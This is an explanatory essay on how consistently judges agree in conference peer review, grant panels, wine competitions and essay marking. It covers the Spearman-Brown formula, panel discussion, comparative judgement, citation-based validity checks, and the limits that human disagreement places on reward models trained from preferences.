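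There may still be a real difference in peer review, because reviewers seem less sure about good papers. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) found that the correlation between reviewers at ICLR 2023 rose from 0.24 at a stated confidence of 2 to 0.49 at a confidence of 5. It also found that higher scores tended to come with lower confidence. A reviewer can be certain something is wrong after finding a broken proof, but may wonder what they missed after finding no mistakes. Lower confidence could make verdicts on good papers less consistent, though the study doesn't show how large the effect is.

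The results of Bast's ESA experiment can be explained without assuming that committees recognise bad papers more reliably than good ones, though the experiment seemed to be the best evidence for that. The other committee accepted none of the 37 papers that one committee considered clear rejects, but turned down four of the 11 clear accepts, counting a paper twice if it was clear to both committees. ESA accepted only about a fifth of its submissions, so a clear reject was much further from the cutoff than a clear accept was. If the two committees' opinions followed bell curves, correlated at 0.75, and were just as reliable about good papers as about bad ones, the other committee would accept about one of the 37 clear rejects and turn down about three of the 11 clear accepts, which is close to what happened.

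### How rough is the comparison?

The range of quality among the items may affect reliability as much as anything the judges do. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms* also picked 232 of the ICLR 2025 submissions to cover the whole range of scores, taking 30 from each of the middle levels and every paper from the sparse extremes. Its estimates imply that the average of a paper's review scores has a reliability of 0.66 across all submissions and 0.90 in the selected sample. With about four reviews per paper, single-judge reliability would rise from 0.33 to about 0.70, even though no reviewer had changed a score.

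Part of that rise is artificial. Papers often have extreme averages partly because their reviewers happened to err in the same direction, so selecting those papers makes the errors look like differences in quality. Even so, a difference in the range of quality being judged could explain much of the gap between peer review and the ASAP essays. Researchers and wineries mostly submit work they think has a chance, while school tests include students who can barely write an essay. The range of quality can't explain everything, though, because the 1961 essays also varied widely.

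Some researchers avoid the problem by ignoring differences between items. As *An ordinal measure of interrater absolute agreement* (2019) explains, they measure how widely judges' scores for each item spread, and compare that with the spread expected from judges who don't agree at all:

agreement index = 1 − (observed variance between judges / variance with no agreement)

This can reverse a ranking. If "no agreement" means using all seven points of the Norwegian funders' scale equally often, then by a rough calculation Foundation Dam's reviewers would score 0.86 on the index and the Kavli Trust's 0.50, even though Foundation Dam had the lower reliability (0.18 against 0.26). The index helps predict how many points apart two reviewers will be, but it is a poor guide to whether they can tell a good application from a weak one.

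The scales also differ. Using a correlation means assuming that each step on a scale represents the same difference in quality, which is doubtful for wine. At one competition that used scores from 50 to 100, judges favoured nearly every multiple of five, and Bodington suggests that such scores may show only the order of the wines. Differences of a few hundredths between rows of the table are therefore not worth interpreting.

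## How much do more judges, discussion and side-by-side comparison help?

Adding judges makes scores much more reliable, and a short formula predicts the improvement fairly well. Discussion brings a panel's members closer to agreement, but doesn't seem to make separate panels more likely to agree with each other. Comparing essays side by side gives reliable scores, probably because each score combines many quick judgments.

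### Averaging several judges

In 1910 the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula for the reliability of an average:

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of a single judge and *k* is the number of judges. The result is the expected correlation between the average scores of two separate panels of *k* judges from the same pool.

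To see why it works, leave out the judges' offsets and set the variance of one judge's scores at 1. Shared quality contributes *r* of that, while taste and occasion noise contribute the other 1 − *r*. Every judge's score contains the same shared quality, so averaging doesn't change it. The judges' tastes and noise are unrelated and partly cancel out, which cuts their variance to (1 − *r*)/*k*. Shared quality's part of the variance that is left is

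*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*)

and multiplying the top and bottom by *k* gives the formula.

Single reviews at NeurIPS in 2021 correlated at about 0.31. For three reviewers, the formula gives (3 × 0.31) / (1 + 2 × 0.31), or 0.57. This doesn't test the formula, because the 0.31 came from applying the same formula in reverse. The last column below assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that each committee accepts the top 23%.

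| Reviewers per paper | Reliability of their average | Accepted papers that a second committee would also accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 51% |
| 6 | 0.73 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 68% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 76% |

Accept precision rises by 14 percentage points when the number of reviewers goes from one to three, but by only eight when it goes from ten to twenty. Cortes and Lawrence also found diminishing returns when they added reviewers to their simulated conference. Twenty reviews for each of the 9,122 submissions in 2021 would have required more than 180,000 reviews, and about a quarter of the programme would still have changed.

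The less judges agree with each other, the more of them are needed for a reliable score. Averaging the scores of three essay readers like those in ASAP, whose scores agreed at 0.75, would give a reliability of 0.90. It would take about a hundred NIH grant reviewers, whose scores agreed at 0.08, to reach the same reliability.

Studies of real panels have suggested much smaller numbers. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* cites one study that found five evaluators to be the best trade-off and another that found reliability was greatest with about ten panel members. Five is a reasonable compromise between cost and reliability. A peak at ten is harder to reconcile with the formula, in which every extra judge adds a little reliability, unless large panels work differently from small ones.

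Ashton's 2012 review of wine judging describes a test by Lawless and colleagues in which the six members of a wine panel had an average repeatability of 0.53, but their averaged scores had a repeatability of 0.90. The formula gives a similar figure, 0.87, for six judges with a repeatability of 0.53. This is the highest value possible under the score model, because the calculation assumes that the judges agree with each other as well as they agree with themselves.

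A repeatability of 0.90 means the same six people would produce nearly the same averages again, but six other people might not. If individual judges' scores correlate at 0.34, Ashton's average for wine, the averages of two different six-person panels should correlate at about 0.76.

Averaging can also fail to improve repeatability. Gawel and Godden found that combining three tasters' scores improved consistency for red wines, but less clearly for whites. Weak agreement among the tasters about the whites could explain this. If three tasters had no preferences in common, averaging would reduce the effect of their stable preferences as much as the random variation in their scores, so the average would be no more repeatable than one taster's scores.

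### Talking it over

Averaging scores works best when judges make their errors independently. But on panels that fund research, a few members usually read each application, and then everyone discusses it.

In 2012, Fogelholm and colleagues found that discussion did not make panel assessments more reliable. They randomly divided 30 reviewers between two panels, and both panels assessed the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland's health research council.

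For *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recreated four NIH panels with 8 to 12 experienced reviewers each, gave them 25 real cancer-research applications, and recorded the meetings. Three members of a panel read each application and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications. After each discussion, the three reviewers announced their final scores, and the other members voted privately, normally within the range of those three scores.

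The scores from before the meetings are a good independent check of the Spearman-Brown formula. Individual reviewers' scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.084. From this, the formula predicts an alpha of 0.22 for averages of three reviewers' scores, and the panels' averages had an alpha of 0.23.

After discussion, the gap between the highest and lowest of the three reviewers' scores fell from roughly two points to roughly one. Agreement within panels rose from 0.09 to 0.67 once the other members had voted, but agreement between different panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05. For the twelve applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the panels' scores grew from 0.7 points to 1.3.

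In one meeting, for example, all three reviewers of an application had settled on a 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for something with such serious problems. All three changed their scores to a 5 within moments. Another panel discussed the same application, and its reviewers gave it an average of 3. Pier and colleagues counted 71 moments in the four meetings when people explained or challenged a score in this way. According to Carnes and Pier, panels that spent more time on such talk also converged more, though they compared only four panels.

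Some of the growing distance between panels is probably an artefact of which applications were discussed. Panels discussed only applications with good preliminary scores, so any application that two panels discussed had started with good scores in both, and its final scores could then move apart. The 0.23 also covers all 25 applications, while the −0.05 can cover only those that panels discussed, which were more alike. Together, the two experiments are decent evidence that discussion doesn't bring panels closer to each other, but weaker evidence that it drives them apart.

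The final score of a twelve-member panel is therefore much less informative than twelve independent opinions. Suppose shared quality accounts for 31% of the variation in scores, and influences specific to each panel, such as a persuasive chair, account for another 10%. The correlation between two panels' average scores could then not exceed 0.31 / (0.31 + 0.10), or 0.76, however many members the panels had.

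Discussion often makes little difference to which grant proposals are funded. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it changes the funding decision for only 10% to 13% of proposals. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that experts' independent scores in the European Union programme were already close to the score they later agreed on. Only one small group assessed each proposal, though, so nobody knows whether another group would have agreed with that score.

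Discussion does have one advantage over averaging, which is that reviewers can share facts. If two reviewers give a paper a 7 and a third gives it a 2 after finding a broken proof, the average of 5.3 doesn't show that the proof is broken. The other two would probably lower their scores if they heard about it, and they would be right to. It is much harder to justify changing a 4 to a 5 because a colleague thinks 4 sounds harsh.

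### Choosing the better of two

In comparative judgement, judges see two essays, choose the better one, and move on to another pair, without giving scores. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people are better at comparing things than at judging them one at a time. Comparison also stops a judge's general harshness or leniency from affecting the result, because someone who thinks both essays are terrible still has to pick one.

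A statistical model then turns the choices into a scale. The usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each essay a score and assumes that the chance of one essay beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

Here *a* and *b* are the essays' scores. If the scores are equal, each essay has a 50% chance of winning. With a gap of 1, the better essay wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, it wins 88%. A computer finds the scores that make the judges' actual choices most likely. Counting wins would give an essay as much credit for beating a weak opponent as for beating a strong one.

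The model has no best score for an essay that wins every comparison, because a higher score always fits the data slightly better. This problem occurs in practice, and *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that in one study of 150 English essays, eight either won or lost every comparison.

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, collected the original choices from 101 sets of comparisons, mostly in education, and calculated reliability in two ways. Scale separation reliability compares the spread of the scores with the model's own estimate of their errors:

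scale separation reliability = (variance of scores − average squared standard error) / variance of scores

The median was 0.91. Split-halves reliability is a more direct measure. The researchers randomly divided the judges into two groups, fitted the model to each group's choices, and correlated the two sets of scores. They repeated this 100 times for each dataset, and the median split-halves reliability across datasets was 0.79.

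Much of the difference is because each half has only 50% of the judgments. The Spearman-Brown formula can correct for this, since restoring the full group is like doubling the number of judges. A split-halves figure of 0.79 becomes (2 × 0.79) / (1 + 0.79), or 0.88. Kinnear and colleagues point out that the formula's original justification doesn't strictly apply here, but the corrected figures were closer to scale separation reliability than the uncorrected ones.

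These figures are high, but they describe the combined judgments of a group, so the fair comparison is with the 0.82 for ten NeurIPS reviewers, not the 0.75 between two individual ASAP readers.

### How many comparisons?

Kinnear and colleagues conclude that collecting ten times as many comparisons as items is generally enough. Each item then appears in about 20 comparisons, since every comparison covers two items. An earlier analysis of 49 education studies found that each item needed to appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and in 26 to 37 for 0.90. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) used simulations and recommended 41 comparisons per item, partly because its aim was an accurate estimate of reliability as well as reliable scores. A test with 150 essays would need 1,500 judgments for each essay to appear 20 times, and 3,075 for 41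 times.

Extra comparisons help less when people's tastes differ. In three of the datasets, members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas. Scale separation reliability stayed below 0.80 even with more than 100 comparisons per item, probably because people often disagree about which ones they like.

The number of judges matters too. In one unpublished study with only nine novice judges, scale separation reliability was 0.76, but split-halves reliability was 0.26, or 0.41 after the correction. If a few people make all the comparisons, their individual tastes affect the scores however many comparisons each makes. The model treats every choice as independent evidence, so its standard errors are too small.

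### The inflated 0.97

The strongest early claims for comparative judgement came from an adaptive version, in which a computer uses the results so far to pair essays that seem close in quality. In theory this wastes fewer judgements, because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one reveals little. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (2012), Whitehouse and Pollitt had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays this way and reported a reliability of 0.97.

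Scale separation reliability is too high when the pairing is adaptive. Suppose all the essays are equally good and the first round of results is pure luck. The computer then mostly pairs early winners with other winners and early losers with other losers. Judges rarely compare essays from the two groups, so later judgments do little to correct the false gap between them. This gap produces a high reliability figure, just as a real difference in quality would.

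Bramley and Vitello investigated the problem by having examiners judge the same 150 GCSE English essays with adaptive pairs and with random ones. The reported reliability was 0.97 for adaptive pairs and 0.72 for random ones, although the number of judgments per essay was similar (14.4 and 13.4). Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, then correlated each set of scores with the students' marks in other English assessments. If reliability had really risen from 0.72 to 0.97, the correlations should have been about 16% higher for the adaptive scores (√(0.97/0.72) is 1.16), but they were slightly lower.

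This seems to settle the dispute about adaptive pairing. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, which is sympathetic to the method, accepts that the adaptive part had a problem. Kinnear and colleagues found the same pattern across studies, with an average reliability of 0.92 for adaptive sessions and 0.85 for other sessions with similar numbers of comparisons.

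With random pairs, the statistic is much more trustworthy, but it can still be too high if judges apply different standards, which is likely with readers like those in Diederich's study. Kinnear and colleagues therefore suggest aiming for at least 0.80 instead of the usual 0.70. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) argues for more direct measures based on how uncertain each item's rank is.

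### Is it the comparing that helps?

Benton and Gallacher tested this using existing marks. Seventeen examiners had already marked all 150 essays out of 40 in the traditional way. For every comparison in the random-pairs study, the researchers took one examiner's marks for the same two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. They then ran these imitation comparisons through the same model as the real ones.

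The resulting scores matched the students' other English marks about as well as scores from real comparisons did. Both matched those marks better than a single examiner's mark did, but adjusting for each examiner's average and spread removed almost half of that advantage. Comparative judgement seems to work mainly because it combines many judgements and corrects for differences in how people use a scale, which ordinary marking could also do.

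The main attraction of comparing is then speed. A comparison took 3.5 minutes on average, while marking one essay took about seven by the researchers' rough estimate. Each comparison gives a judgment on two essays, so it is about four times as fast per judgment. But at 13.4 judgments per essay, comparing took about 23 minutes of examiners' time per essay, enough for three examiners to mark it in full. The fair test of comparative judgement is therefore against the average of three examiners' marks, adjusted for each examiner's harshness.

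Comparing may help more when judges have no training. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023), crowdworkers assessed students' short answers by either categorizing them or comparing them in pairs. Agreement was higher with comparison (0.80 versus 0.66), as was accuracy (86% versus 73%). The accuracy figures are hard to compare because a guess between two answers is right half the time and some pairs are easy. Still, it makes sense that people who have never learned a scale would find it easier to judge without one.

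Exam boards have other reasons to hesitate. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, mention the cost of judging each essay so many times and the lack of transparency, since a list of wins and losses doesn't show a student what was wrong with an essay. They also developed a compromise called levels-only marking, in which examiners choose a level for each skill but not an exact mark within it. That could save enough time for several people to mark each essay.

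### What averaging leaves in place

Averaging scores does not remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long essays. Comparative judgement does not remove it either, so longer essays will still win too often.

Cortes and Lawrence argue that some inconsistency may be useful when judges share a bias, because it stops committees from rejecting the same kind of paper every time. Suppose a paper deserves a place at a conference, but reviewers as a group undervalue its approach and rate it only 0.3 standard deviations above the average submission. If the conference accepts 23% of papers and individual reviewers' scores correlate at 0.31, the paper has a 22% chance of acceptance with three reviewers and an 8% chance with twenty. Over four attempts at similar conferences, its chance of getting in at least once is 62% with three reviewers and 27% with twenty. Inconsistency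 helps undeserving papers in the same way.

The average also depends on who the judges are. If the opinion English teachers share with each other correlates at 0.70 with the opinion business executives share with each other, and a panel from each group produces averages with a reliability of 0.90, the two panels' averages will correlate at 0.70 × 0.90, or 0.63. Adding more people to both panels could never raise this correlation above 0.70.

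Split-halves reliability can't reveal this problem, because both halves come from the same group of judges. Whitehouse and Pollitt encountered it in their study of geography essays, where judges needed to be teaching at the level they were judging. Adding more teachers who didn't teach at that level would have made the ranking more reliable, but it would still have reflected the wrong standard.

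## Does agreement among judges track anything outside them?

Agreement among judges tracks outside measures to some extent. Papers and grant proposals that reviewers like tend to earn more citations later, but the relationship is weak, especially among papers that a conference accepts. Critics score wines with gold medals barely higher than wines with lesser medals.

If two committees disagree about a paper, one of them must be wrong, but they can also agree and both be wrong. In an example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees that accepted papers based on the number of references would always agree without assessing the papers' merit. Checking whether committees are right requires a measure that doesn't come from reviewers, and researchers have mostly used citations.

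### The papers of 2014, seven years later

Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of all 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared at other conferences or in journals. Because a few papers receive a huge share of all citations, Cortes and Lawrence used the logarithm of each count, which makes the step from 10 citations to 100 as large as that from 100 to 1,000.

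| Reviewers' average rating | Papers | Correlation with later citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 |
| Potential for major impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 |
| Confidence in their own review | 414 accepted | 0.25 |

The first correlation has a standard error of 0.05, so it could easily be zero. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

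Combining the accepted and rejected papers gives a much stronger correlation, but it is misleading because the accepted papers came out earlier and probably gained extra readers from appearing at the conference.

Oddly, reviewers' confidence predicted a paper's citations better than their opinion of it did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect the reason is clear writing, which makes reviewers surer of themselves and also attracts citations. The two committees' confidence ratings for the same papers correlated at 0.39, so confidence seems to depend partly on the paper.

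Noise in the ratings makes the relationship look weaker than it is. The two committees' average ratings correlated at 0.55 for quality and 0.27 for impact. Using these figures to correct for noise, in the same way as for essay readers' scores, gives correlations of about 0.07 for quality and 0.31 for impact. Reviewers' shared opinion about impact may be moderately informative, but three reviewers are too few to measure it well.

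### Looking only at the winners

The contrast between accepted and rejected papers is less telling than it looks, because a correlation shrinks when a sample includes only a narrow range of scores. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, while their citations still vary for every other reason. If the correlation among all submissions is *r*, then in a group chosen by score it becomes

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

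where *u* is the spread of scores in the group divided by the spread among all submissions.

Suppose scores correlate with citations at 0.30 across all submissions, and the conference accepts the quarter with the highest scores. If scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is 0.49 times that of all submissions among accepted papers and 0.73 times among rejected ones. These narrower spreads would lower the correlation to 0.15 for accepted papers and 0.22 for rejected papers, even though reviewers judged both groups equally well.

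Cortes and Lawrence found exactly 0.22 for the rejected papers. Their 0.05 for accepted papers is about two standard errors below 0.15, so reviewers may have been a little worse at judging good papers, but most of the evidence for that claim comes from how the conference selected them. (Area chairs don't go strictly by score, so the real narrowing was somewhat milder than in this example.)

Larger samples also suggest that the correlation for accepted papers is small rather than zero. In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) found correlations of 0.12 to 0.19 for papers that ICLR accepted from 2018 to 2023, and only 0.09 to 0.10 for NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023. With more than 2,000 papers a year, these correlations are too large to attribute to chance, but they wouldn't help anyone predict which paper will be influential.

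### What citations miss

Citation counts don't show whether a company adopted a method or a government changed a policy because of a paper. Hoepner and colleagues add that citations depend on how popular the field and the authors are. When they separated the ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation between citations and review scores grew stronger in some fields and vanished in others.

Reviewers may also be judging something that citations don't measure. The 2014 instructions described papers that are technically strong but unlikely to lead to much further research, and such a paper should get a high quality score but few citations. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, describes a study in which Teplitskiy and Bakanic found no significant relationship between review scores and citations for 167 articles that the American Sociological Review published in the 1970s. The reviewers had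 mostly commented on whether the arguments were sound, and only about 6% of their negative comments concerned the choice of topic.

One alternative to counting citations is to measure whether a paper changed the direction of research. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) does this for 22,302 ICLR submissions, using a model that gives each paper two positions in the citation network, one reflecting the work it builds on and the other reflecting the work that builds on it. A large distance between the two suggests that the paper changed the direction of later research. Review scores had practically no correlation with this distance (at most 0.005 in either direction), and the distance was no larger for accepted papers than for rejected ones.

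This zero correlation isn't strong evidence that reviewers fail to recognise original work, because the measure itself is doubtful. It ranks one winner of an ICLR best-paper award below 90% of submissions, because later work stayed close to the ideas the paper had built on.

### Do authors know better?

Su, Collina and colleagues asked authors who had submitted several papers to ICML 2023 to rank them (*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, 2025). They then counted each paper's citations over 16 months and compared the authors' top and bottom choices with the papers that reviewers scored highest and lowest. Weijie Su is also the person who proposed adjusting review scores to fit such rankings.

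| Who ranked the papers | Accepted papers: average citations of top and bottom choice | Rejected papers: average citations of top and bottom choice |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 27.4 and 13.8 | 12.4 and 6.4 |
| Reviewers, after authors' replies | 25.6 and 17.6 | 10.0 and 9.2 |

Su and colleagues conclude that authors predict citations better than reviewers do. But for accepted papers, the result depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first and reviewers scored below the authors' other submissions. The comparison covers 280 authors, so this paper adds about 3.5 citations to the average for the authors' top choices and to the average for the reviewers' bottom choices. Without it, by a rough calculation, the gap between top and bottom choices would be about 10 citations for the authors and 11 for the reviewers.

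The authors' advantage over reviewers was clearer among the rejected papers. Authors' favourites got nearly twice as many citations as their least favourites, while papers with high and low review scores got almost the same number. Authors may have widened the gap by promoting their favourites, although it remained when Su and colleagues accounted for self-citations and for how early authors posted their papers online.

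In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to give ratings that match later citations rather than human opinion. They tested it on 1,000 papers that conferences had rejected and other venues later published. The model's ratings correlated with citations at 0.78, compared with 0.49 for human reviewers' ratings.

The human figure is hard to believe, because reviewers' average rating was 5.3 for the most cited tenth of these papers and 5.1 for the least cited tenth, which would normally mean a correlation close to zero. Rasool and colleagues also chose the 1,000 papers because they had the most citations, which an editor can't do with new submissions. The study shows that a model can be trained on an outcome instead of on reviewers' judgments, but it is weak evidence of how much better the model's judgments would be.

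### NIH scores and later research

Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better review scores produced more publications, citations and patents. NIH scores are percentiles, and 0 is the best. Among applicants with similar records, in the same field and year, grants that scored about ten percentile points worse received 15% fewer citations and produced 7% fewer publications. Reviewers had therefore learned something from the applications that they couldn't have got from the applicants' CVs.

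Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, since NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant with above-median citations had a better score than a randomly chosen grant with below-median citations 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

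The two papers seem to contradict each other, and Clancy suspects the reason is how they model citations. Li and Agha estimated percentage changes, which suits data where a few grants get a huge number of citations, while Fang and colleagues used the raw counts. Clancy prefers using percentage changes but thinks both papers show that the scores are fairly uninformative.

They may have found nearly the same thing. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% drop is 44 citations, or about 0.08 standard deviations. Since ten percentile points is about one standard deviation of the scores, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08, which explains less than 1% of the variation in citations. An effect this small can be worth having across thousands of grants and still be useless for predicting what any one of them will produce.

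Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify only the top 20% of applications, and NIH could choose among them at random. If NIH would otherwise fund the top 10%, the average funded application would score about five points worse, which on Li and Agha's estimate would mean around 8% fewer citations. That is a real loss, but it might be worth accepting if the lottery saved reviewers enough time.

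These studies leave out the applications that NIH turned down. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, found that funded applications cover a much narrower range of scores than applications in general, so these studies are affected by the same shrinkage as studies of accepted conference papers.

In 2009, NIH spent $1.7 billion of stimulus money on projects it wouldn't normally have funded, which gave researchers a rare chance to see how lower-ranked proposals turn out. Clancy reports that Park, Lee and Kim compared these projects with ordinary grants. An ordinary grant produced 13% more publications than a stimulus grant, and had a 7% chance of leading to one of the most cited papers, compared with 4%. The projects reviewers ranked higher did better as a group, but many of those they would have left unfunded also did well.

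### Papers that journals turned away

Journal reviewers also predict a paper's citations somewhat better than chance. Clancy describes a study by Card and DellaVigna of about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Papers with better reviews later got more citations, even among those the journals rejected, so publication in a famous journal can't fully explain the difference.

*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* addresses the same problem by comparing each rejected manuscript with other papers in the journal that eventually published it. In that study, the rejected manuscripts received on average about 40% as many citations as the median paper in that journal.

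The best-known failure comes from three medical journals, the Annals of Internal Medicine, the BMJ and The Lancet. Siler, Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals rejected the 14 that later received the most citations, as Clancy recounts.

The journals could have missed all of the top 14 papers by chance. They accepted only 62 of the manuscripts, and another 757 were published elsewhere. If the editors had picked 62 of these 819 papers at random, they would have missed all 14 about one time in three. The result suggests that the journals had little ability to spot the most influential papers, but it doesn't show that they were biased against them. Referees weren't mainly to blame for the misses. Of the 15 most cited papers, 12 had been rejected by at least one journal without being sent out for review, as had 77% of all the manuscripts.

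Comparisons with average citation counts also need care, because most papers fall below the average when a few have very high counts. In Su and colleagues' data, the average was 14.7 citations, and fewer than a quarter of papers reached it. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports that only 38% of papers rejected by one social-simulation journal and later published elsewhere got more citations than that journal's average article. The rejected papers may still have been cited as often as its typical article.

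### Medals and critics

Wine has no equivalent of citations, so the nearest test compares competition judges with professional critics. Bitter (2018) made this comparison for 849 medal-winning wines. Critics scored the gold medal winners barely higher than the winners of other medals, although the results varied by competition.

Noise in competition verdicts and critics' scores would be enough to make critics score gold-medal wines only slightly higher than other medal winners. Verdicts from two American competitions correlate at about 0.11, and scores from two Australian critics at about 0.43. With that much noise, a competition's verdicts could correlate with one critic's scores at no more than √(0.11 × 0.43), or about 0.22, even if judges and critics wanted exactly the same things from a wine. If the top 15% of entries won gold and the next 45% won other medals, the critic's average score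 would then be about a quarter of a standard deviation higher for the golds than for the other medal winners. That is less than one point for a critic whose scores have a standard deviation of three.

Bitter's result therefore doesn't show that judges and critics have different standards. But it means that a shopper looking for a wine that critics would like shouldn't pay much extra for a gold medal, at least without knowing which competition awarded it. Critics are also only another group of judges, so even close agreement between the two groups wouldn't have shown that either was right.

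### Mistakes that judges share

Information about a wine can change what people think of its taste. Bodington describes an experiment, published by Ashton in 2014, in which judges rated New Jersey wines higher when they believed the wines came from California, and rated Californian wines lower when they believed they came from New Jersey.

If everyone on a panel believes the same false label, agreement goes up and accuracy goes down. The scores of the invented judges in the first section have 4 units of variance from shared quality, 3 from taste and 2 from occasion noise, so they correlate with each other at 4/9, or 0.44, and with shared quality at 0.67. If labels unrelated to quality add 2 units of variance and affect every judge equally, the correlation between judges rises to 6/11, or 0.55, but each judge's correlation with the quality they would have perceived without the labels falls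 to 0.60.

However many judges the panel had, the correlation between its average and that quality could never exceed 0.82.

If wines from one region really are better on average, a true label showing the region could help a judge score more accurately. But it would also put an excellent wine from an unfashionable region at a disadvantage, and giving such wines a fair chance is much of the reason for tasting blind.

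Hiding the label also leaves other influences in place. Bodington cites evidence that red wines tend to get higher ratings than white ones, and that the colour of the lighting and the type of music changed the ratings of more than 3,000 novice tasters. People in one room share the same light and music, so these effects would look like agreement about the wine. Some judges have also told Bodington that competition officials asked them to give more gold medals to keep entrants happy.

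Length may work in a similar way for essays. Strong writers often have more to say in the time allowed, so a long essay can be a sign of skill, but graders may also just be impressed by a full page. Graders could agree with each other in either case. Comparing their scores with students' later work could help distinguish the two explanations, because scores that reflect skill should predict that work better than word count does.

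The score adds nothing to the word count if its correlation with later grades is only as high as this product:

(correlation of score with length) × (correlation of length with later grades)

Suppose essay scores correlate at 0.80 with length and at 0.40 with later grades. If length correlates with later grades at 0.50, it could account for the whole correlation between scores and grades (0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40), and a college could save money by counting words instead of hiring graders. If length correlates with later grades at only 0.30, it accounts for just 0.24 of the 0.40, so the graders have noticed something useful that a word count misses.

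Benton and Gallacher's GCSE study is a partial test. Combining many judgments improved the match with students' other English marks, so graders' shared opinion seems to reflect something that is also present in a student's other work. But English examiners gave those other marks too, and they may have the same bias toward long answers. Grades in a university history course would be a more independent check, though historians may also favor long essays.

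## What limit does disagreement set on a system trained on human preferences?

Disagreement limits how often a system can match one person's choices, but it doesn't stop the system from learning what most people prefer. If two people agree on 75% of pairs, even a perfect system that doesn't know who is choosing will match a random person's choice only 75% to 85% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread across the pairs.

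### From choices to a trained system

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained systems to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short segments of behaviour they preferred. People judged less than 1% of what the systems did. Chatbot developers now use much the same method, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe in detail:

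1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person, called an annotator, picks the better one.
3. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score.
4. The developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model, as comparative judgement does. There, each essay simply has its own score, but a reward model has to work out the score from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has judged. Training makes the following penalty as small as possible across all the choices:

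penalty = ln(1 + e^−(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer))

The penalty is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower.

In the ideal case, the fourth step changes the chance of each answer in a simple way:

new chance is proportional to old chance × e^(β × score)

Here β is how strongly the training favours high scores. When one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies the odds that the system gives the higher-scoring answer rather than the other by 2.7 if β is 1 and by 20 if β is 3.

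### The limit on test accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model on human choices that weren't in its training data, by counting how often it scores the chosen answer higher. If a share *p* of people prefer answer A to answer B, a model that favours A will match a random person with probability *p*, and one that favours B with probability 1 − *p*. No model can do better than the larger of these two probabilities.

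To connect this limit with agreement, let *d* be the gap between the larger and the smaller share, so that an 85–15 split has a *d* of 0.70. The larger share is (1 + *d*)/2. Two random people agree if both pick A or both pick B, which has probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², or (1 + *d*²)/2. Averaged over all the pairs in a test, this gives

best possible accuracy = (1 + average of *d*) / 2

agreement = (1 + average of *d*²) / 2

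Since *d* lies between 0 and 1, *d*² is never larger than *d*, and the best possible accuracy is never below the agreement rate. The average of *d* also can't exceed the square root of the average of *d*². If *a* is the agreement rate, that square root is √(2*a* − 1), so

*a* ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

| Pairs on which two people agree | Lowest the limit can be | Highest the limit can be |
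|---|---|---|
| 58% | 58% | 70% |
| 61% | 61% | 73% |
| 67% | 67% | 79% |
| 75% | 75% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

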